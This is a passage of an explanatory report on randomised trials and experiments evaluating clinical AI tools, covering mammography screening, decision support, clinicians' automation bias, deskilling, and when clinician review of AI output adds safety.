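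Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster randomised trial, which would randomly assign clinicians to have access to the model or not, then compare their patients. Randomising clinicians avoids asking a doctor to use the model for one patient and ignore it for the next. The trial need not be very large if the harm is large. About 300 patients with fast tumours, half in each arm, would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25%, though the trial would need somewhat more because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators' monitoring documents for concentrating on predictive performance, which would miss the harm.

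Developers could also build models that predict a patient's outcome both with and without treatment. This requires records of comparable patients who had each kind of care, which the pneumonia records lacked for people with asthma.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, so a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

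The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and either before the next screening is due or within two years. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
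|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. They therefore do not establish ecancer's claim that AI reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

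The researchers had asked an easier question, whether AI would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. They could rule that out because the upper end of the range was an 18% increase. The 20% limit, about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women, is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

The trial is good evidence that this software can save work without a large loss of safety. An earlier analysis found that the software cut radiologists' reading by 44%, which matters where radiologists are scarce. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so a clinic with less experienced staff might get different results.

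### Why finding more cancers may not help

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so the AI group had 65 more diagnosed cancers in total. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that the other group also had but that nobody had diagnosed by the end of the follow-up.

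Some of these tumours would have caused symptoms or shown up at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused trouble, because some tumours grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else first. Finding such a tumour is called overdiagnosis. The diagnosis is correct, but the woman may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without benefit.

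Overdiagnosis also raises a test's measured sensitivity. Suppose software had found 65 harmless tumours that the Swedish radiologists missed, and had made no other difference. The same 93 women would still have had interval cancers, but the number of cancers found at screening would have risen from 262 to 327 and the total number of cancers from 355 to 420, raising sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9%.

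Some of the detailed results are reassuring. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These numbers are small, though, and invasive tumours can be harmless too.

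Later screening rounds could help show whether AI found the extra cancers early or overdiagnosed them. If the group screened without AI catches up over the next few years, AI mostly found them early. If the difference of about 65 cancers persists, many were probably overdiagnosed. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that studies of future rounds would help show the long-term benefits and risks. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would be a more direct test, but it would require many more women and take many years.

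### A stethoscope that few doctors used

An accurate tool also does nothing for patients if no one uses it. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested a device that records heart sounds and electrical signals to check for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that the researchers randomly assigned 96 British general practices, with 701,933 registered patients, to receive the device and training, while 109 practices continued as usual.

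Practices with the device did not find more heart failure. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, quotes a detection rate 0.94 times that of the other practices (plausible range 0.86 to 1.02). The trial found no difference for the other two conditions either.

The main reason was probably that doctors seldom used the AI stethoscope. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports nearly 13,000 examinations in a year, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. ICT&health's *AI-stethoscoop werkt, maar heeft weinig invloed op praktijk* reports that 40% of the practices had stopped using it within a year and another 40% used it little. Staff had to type the results into the patient's record by hand and arrange any further tests themselves.

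Patients whom doctors examined with the device received more heart diagnoses than patients who had an ordinary examination. This is much weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because doctors presumably chose the device for patients they already suspected of having heart problems. The trial therefore doesn't show whether regular use of the stethoscope would help. Giving it to practices, with training, was not enough to increase diagnoses, and even an increase would not have shown whether patients lived longer or felt better.

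*Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a systematic review of ten studies of AI decision support in general practice. One tool that reads heart tracings raised the odds of diagnosing a weak heart by about a third, but a tool for finding dementia did not increase diagnoses. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. Two trials are too few to draw a general conclusion about AI in primary care, but they don't support the assumption that better detection improves patients' health.

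### Language models in real consultations

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. The clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an early study of about 40,000 visits. Reviewers found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it.

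A later randomised trial of almost the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

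The raw rates are slightly misleading because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the tool's true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

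In a sample of 2,000 records, the odds that experts rated a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 70% higher when the record was written with the tool. On this basis, University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the trial as a success for decision-making. However, the trial found no significant difference in whether patients received antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, but the 4 cents excludes the system's other costs.

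A study in Nigeria suggests one reason why better records may not lead to better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked community health workers at two clinics in Kano to write a plan for each patient, then revise it after reading a language model's comments. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, and the analysis of the physicians' judgements included 491 of them.

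The health workers found the comments helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the revised plans dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and did not detect significantly more disease.

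Reviewers who see only a patient's notes can judge only whether a plan fits those notes. If a health worker never noticed a patient's swollen legs, a plan that ignores them can look excellent to the reviewer. This weakens the earlier Kenyan result and the ratings of records in the later trial, since both depend on written notes. The Nigerian study could not measure health outcomes because physicians decided everyone's treatment. Its health workers had also trained mainly in community outreach and basic care, whereas Kenya's clinical officers train in clinical medicine.

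Two other recent studies tested language models that talk to patients directly, but neither showed that patients became healthier. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, in which a chatbot took each patient's history before the appointment. Consultations were 28.7% shorter (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4), and both doctors and patients thought communication was better. Saving time is a benefit where patients wait months to see a specialist. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study of Google's AMIE with 98 patients in Boston, in which supervising clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety.

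### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for benefit when doctors already know that acting on a correct result helps. Broken hips are an example, because the patient is in pain, doctors know how to treat the fracture, and missing it does obvious harm. If a program finds more fractures of the same kind on X-rays with no more false alarms, and staff act on its results, patients will almost certainly benefit, and a randomised trial would add little.

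Each of those conditions can fail. The mammography software may have found a different kind of case, including tumours that would never have caused harm. Doctors mostly did not use the stethoscope. In the radiotherapy example, the prediction was correct but did not identify who would benefit from treatment. A developer who wants to use accuracy as evidence of benefit should therefore have to show that the tool finds the same sort of disease as the test it replaces, that treatment works for the patients it finds, and that staff use it.

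A trial is needed when a model leads doctors to withhold treatment, to treat milder or earlier disease, or to choose between treatments whose effects vary between patients. A program used to send pneumonia patients home therefore needs a trial. So does a sepsis alarm, because early antibiotics save some patients but only harm others. London, who asked for such trials instead of explanations, would presumably agree.

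Developers object that trials take too long for software that changes every few months. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Swedish trial began in 2021 with version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. The trial's main result appeared in 2026. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time its results came out. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

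This is a fair objection to treating an old failure as final, but it doesn't show that a newer tool works. A newer model may give better advice, but that will change little if clinicians ignore the advice or if recovery depends mainly on whether patients can afford the medicine. Trials can also be quick. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their patients in 12 weeks because the clinics already kept electronic records and the outcome took only 14 days to appear. A hospital group that plans to introduce a tool in stages could run a trial with little extra effort by randomizing the order in which wards receive it. It could later test an updated version by giving it to a random half of its clinicians.

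Not every update needs a new trial. If a trial has shown that a mammography program helps when it sends certain women for further tests, accuracy tests could reasonably be enough for a new version that picks out nearly the same women. A version that finds many more small tumours should go through another trial, because the earlier one did not test whether the women with these additional tumours benefit from treatment.

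Effects on rare outcomes are hard to measure without very large trials. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial. No developer could run a trial that large for every version of its tool. Large health systems could share the work by agreeing on one outcome and randomising their clinicians in the same way, much as the four American systems agreed on one method for testing Epic's second sepsis model.

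## Does a clinician's review catch a model's errors?

In the Kenyan trial, the software only gave advice and a clinician decided what to do. Much law and professional policy depends on this arrangement. American law exempts some decision-support software from device rules because a clinician can check it, and in June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions by itself. These rules protect patients only if clinicians notice when a model is wrong. Researchers have tested whether they do by deliberately giving them bad advice, and the clinicians often followed it.

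### Biased advice, with and without explanations

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known of these experiments, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each was due to see two cases without a model, three with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

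Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have made no difference to the harm from biased advice, since the results are compatible with anything from a 2.7-point loss in accuracy to a 7.2-point gain. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without help. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians' accuracy did not recover even though the heat maps gave a warning by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

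Explanations have added little in other experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Explanations may also persuade people when they shouldn't. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some explanations contained errors. These findings are a problem for the American exemption, which depends on showing clinicians the basis of a recommendation.

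### Whether experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

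| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists did not read the same mammograms without suggestions, so we cannot tell from the study how many they would have rated correctly alone. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

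Very experienced readers did better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a bulging artery where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the scans clear in 19 of 30 readings without these false findings, but in only 7 with them. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group probably had only three readers, so differences between individuals may explain much of the gap between groups.

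A trial in lung pathology seems more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists lost accuracy after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so pathologists had few chances to be misled. They adopted a wrong answer to the patient's detriment 12 times, or once for every ten model errors. That is still much better than the mammography result. Hospitals should ask for the rate per model error, because the 0.6% mostly reflects the model's accuracy.

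### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

A clinician who relies on a model every day may become worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced a program to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the program, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

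The study was observational, and critics offered other explanations for its findings. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Allan Tucker noted that the endoscopy department had gone through major changes during the study.

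van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accepted that the change might be real but argued that it need not be harmful. If a program reliably finds growths, doctors can spend more of their attention on exposing the whole bowel wall. The danger comes when the program fails or is unavailable, so they suggested regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń's team replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses. They added that if doctors do lose skill, randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups would have been performing below their usual standard.

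*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. In the Norwegian one, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using a detection program. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

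| Endoscopists | Before the program | While using it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss, because the statistical range for experienced endoscopists extends to a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a decline. The evidence justifies monitoring doctors' unaided performance but does not yet show that AI causes them to lose skill.

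### When the model alone does better

Experiments with language models raise a different problem, because the model alone often scores higher than the doctors who use it. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that access to the model raised the median score by a statistically insignificant two points, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

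One possible reason was that doctors did not know how to use the model well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnosis with theirs and comment on any disagreement. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites them. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer.

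| Experiment | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without it |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In the second experiment, the model's lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant, and the model's score is given as 90% in the paper's abstract, not 87%. In a later trial by Goh's group, which *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors had to choose treatment and other care. With GPT-4 they scored higher but took longer, and they still did not clearly beat the model alone.

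The model's score in the last row is calculated from counts published by Chanda and colleagues. In 736 decisions, CORA was right 644 times. The doctors were right 521 times alone and 608 times after seeing CORA's answers, but copying it every time would have given them 36 more correct answers. They corrected 31 of its 92 errors and gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right.

In general, review makes decisions more accurate only if:

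c × e > w × (1 − e)

Here e is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that clinicians correct, and w is the share of correct outputs that clinicians replace with wrong ones. For CORA, e was 12.5%, c was 34% and w was 10.4%, so the doctors' review corrected 4.2% of all outputs and spoiled 9.1%. The condition gets harder to meet as a model improves. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time and doctors still corrected a third of its errors, they would have to spoil less than about 0.7% of its correct outputs to meet the condition.

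The formula treats all errors as equally bad. The doctors' review of CORA would have been worthwhile if the errors they corrected were on average more than about twice as harmful as the ones they introduced.

According to Medical Economics, an essay in JAMA in August 2026 used evidence of this kind to argue that AI working alone may soon provide better care than doctors in some settings, and that having doctors oversee it could make care worse. The essay relies partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining a person with AI helps only when the person was already better than the AI (Physicians Practice, 2026). Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) notes that two of the essay's authors have a commercial interest. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs a company that provides primary care online. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told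 Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

The experiments support the essay for written cases, but in a written case somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to record. The doctor and the model have the same information, so the doctor loses the main advantage of being in the room. A score on written cases therefore doesn't show that a model could manage the whole consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is closer to practice, because the AI made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. It concludes that the value of such AI may depend on how doctors use the output as they reason, as well as on the model's capability.

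### Why reviewers miss errors

When a model is usually right, a reviewer learns to expect to agree with it. The lung pathologists saw about one wrong prediction in 44. Experiments usually include many more errors, so researchers can measure their effect with few participants. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, one group received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. The 44 participants, doctors in Pakistan, had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could ignore the advice. Those who received the errors still scored 14 points lower than those who received sound advice. If doctors are less watchful when errors are rarer, each error could have a greater effect in practice.

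Doctors also have less time in practice than in experiments. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, they spent more than ten minutes on each written case. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, and in that time the clinician also had to talk to the patient, examine them and write notes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected medical experts who were estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one 38 times and corrected a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made their estimates less accurate.

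A second reader is most useful when the two readers make different mistakes, but the dermatologists and CORA were often wrong on the same questions. Before seeing CORA's answers, the dermatologists were wrong on 48% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 27% of those it got right. For difficult decisions, a doctor may have no reliable answer to compare with the model's. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI chose the best treatment for complex sepsis cases in only 106 of 225 decisions.

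A doctor's answer can also influence the model's. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A doctor who takes the model's agreement as confirmation may only be seeing their own answer repeated.

Some errors come from cues that people cannot see, such as the traces of race or scanner type that networks can detect in an X-ray. A careful radiologist may still notice that the result is wrong, but cannot tell what caused it or which other results to distrust. Doctors may also have a motive to agree with the model. Tucker suggested to the Science Media Centre that agreeing with AI could seem less risky than having to defend overruling it.

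Clinicians also reject good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's group in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The model had a better AUC than 78% of them, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave it too little weight. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the software's most serious warnings and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed only 195 in full, and Agweyu and colleagues report that the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. Training that simply tells clinicians to be more sceptical could therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

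### Changing how clinicians review

One proposal is that clinicians should record their own judgement before they see the model's. This preserves an independent opinion, but clinicians may still abandon it. The dermatologists recorded their own answer first for every question. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and the dermatologists themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so they may also have been less sure of their own answers in those 23 cases.

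Having doctors form an opinion before seeing the model's has not raised average accuracy either. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the model's opinion before or after forming their own, and total scores were similar, at 85% for those who saw it first and 82% for those who saw it after. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. One would expect this when the model is better than the doctors. The experiment also did not include planted errors, and an independent first opinion should help most in catching those. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which teams did better when clinicians considered the model's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. The meta-analysis also found that teams outperformed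 both the clinician alone and the model alone less often than researchers had expected.

Another idea is to show clinicians how uncertain a model is. In Rajpurkar's study, AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and uncertain predictions made radiologists perform worse. A model can also express uncertainty by listing several possible diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received such a list for radiology cases were 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deciding when to show a prediction therefore seems more useful than showing its uncertainty.

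Rajpurkar proposes going further and dividing the cases, so that the model reads those where its confidence is high and clinicians read the rest, seeing the model's prediction only when they are unsure. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a related system, which learned when to accept a model's result and when to defer to radiologists. On past British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. The Swedish mammography trial, which had at least one radiologist read every image, is the best evidence from live patients that a more cautious division can be safe.

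Sending clinicians only the cases a model is unsure about has two weaknesses. A model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong, as when a pathology classifier called an obvious cancer normal because of the hospital it came from, and no clinician would see such a case. The division can also change how clinicians read the remaining cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists who receive a list with an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously change their threshold. A hospital can reduce the first weakness by also sending a radiologist a random sample of the cases the model is confident about.

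### Care without a clinician checking each case

#### Screening for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, has worked without a clinician reviewing each case for longer than almost any other AI device. A member of staff with brief training photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If the pictures are too poor, it gives no result. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease in their trial, and could fully analyse the results of 819.

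Several protections take the place of review. The software is limited to one question about a defined group of patients, and it had to meet the trial's performance thresholds. A specialist examines everyone it flags and catches the false alarms, but nobody checks the negative results. The software would miss about 30 people in every 1,000 if its sensitivity were about 87%, as in the trial, and roughly a quarter of patients had the disease. The main protection for those people is the next yearly test, which is reasonable for a disease that usually develops slowly but would be useless for sepsis.

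A review by the patient's usual doctor would probably add little, because most primary care doctors seldom read retinal photographs. Referring everyone to a specialist has a different problem, which is that many people never go. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. Without the AI examination, many patients would probably have gone unexamined.

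Someone is also answerable when the device fails. Since 2019, the AMA has held that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures. This policy is easier to apply to the device than to software that gives advice, because no clinician had the chance to overrule the device's result.

#### Prescribing in Utah

According to Becker's Hospital Review, Utah already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions when it began a new pilot on October 5, 2026. In the pilot, an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review the AI's decisions after the prescriptions are issued, and then they check a weekly sample.

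The purpose of review changes over these stages. In the first, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. Later reviews can still lead to a correction, but the patient may have already started the treatment. A weekly sample mainly shows whether the system as a whole is working, and most patients in that stage will have no physician review their case. They are protected by the narrow range of drugs, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Renewals are protected differently, because a clinician originally chose the medicine. But the patient's kidneys may have got worse since then, so an automatic renewal is safe only if the system asks about such changes or checks recent tests.

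Reviewing 100 or 500 patients can reliably reveal only fairly common errors. Suppose the AI issues a dangerous prescription to one patient in 200. The chance of seeing no such error among the first 100 patients is about 60%, and among the first 500 it is about 8%. That assumes physicians recognise every error. If they noticed only a third, as the dermatologists did with CORA, 500 reviews would still have about a 43% chance of finding nothing, so a clean record could reflect missed errors rather than a safe AI.

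### What would show when review adds safety

The most useful trial would compare the model's decision for each patient with the clinician's decisions before and after seeing it. Researchers would then establish the right answer from biopsies, later tests or the patient's recovery, and rate how harmful each error was. That would give the values in the formula above, weighted by harm. If clinicians recorded a first opinion, hospitals could collect most of these data during ordinary care. They should separately analyse cases in which the clinician had information that was not in the model's input, because review is most likely to help in those cases.

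Such a study must be large because errors are rare. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians correct about a third of its errors, researchers would need more than 4,000 cases to measure that proportion to within ten percentage points. Planting errors is quicker. Airport security staff routinely see fake images of weapons among the real luggage, and a hospital could similarly add old mammograms with known cancers to a radiologist's list and give them falsely low AI scores. Missing one of these cancers would not put any current patient at risk. The hospital should plant errors rarely, or radiologists will be more alert than usual.

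Utah could do the same with its physician reviewers by adding invented patients whose AI prescriptions are wrong. It could also publish how many real prescriptions the physicians changed, and ask other doctors, without telling them which version came from the AI, whether the changes were improvements. If the reviewers caught most of the planted errors and their changes were usually right, Utah would have good reason to require their approval for many more than 100 patients. If they caught few, ending the review stage early would add little risk for patients, and the state would do better to tighten the list of drugs and the questions the AI must ask before prescribing them.
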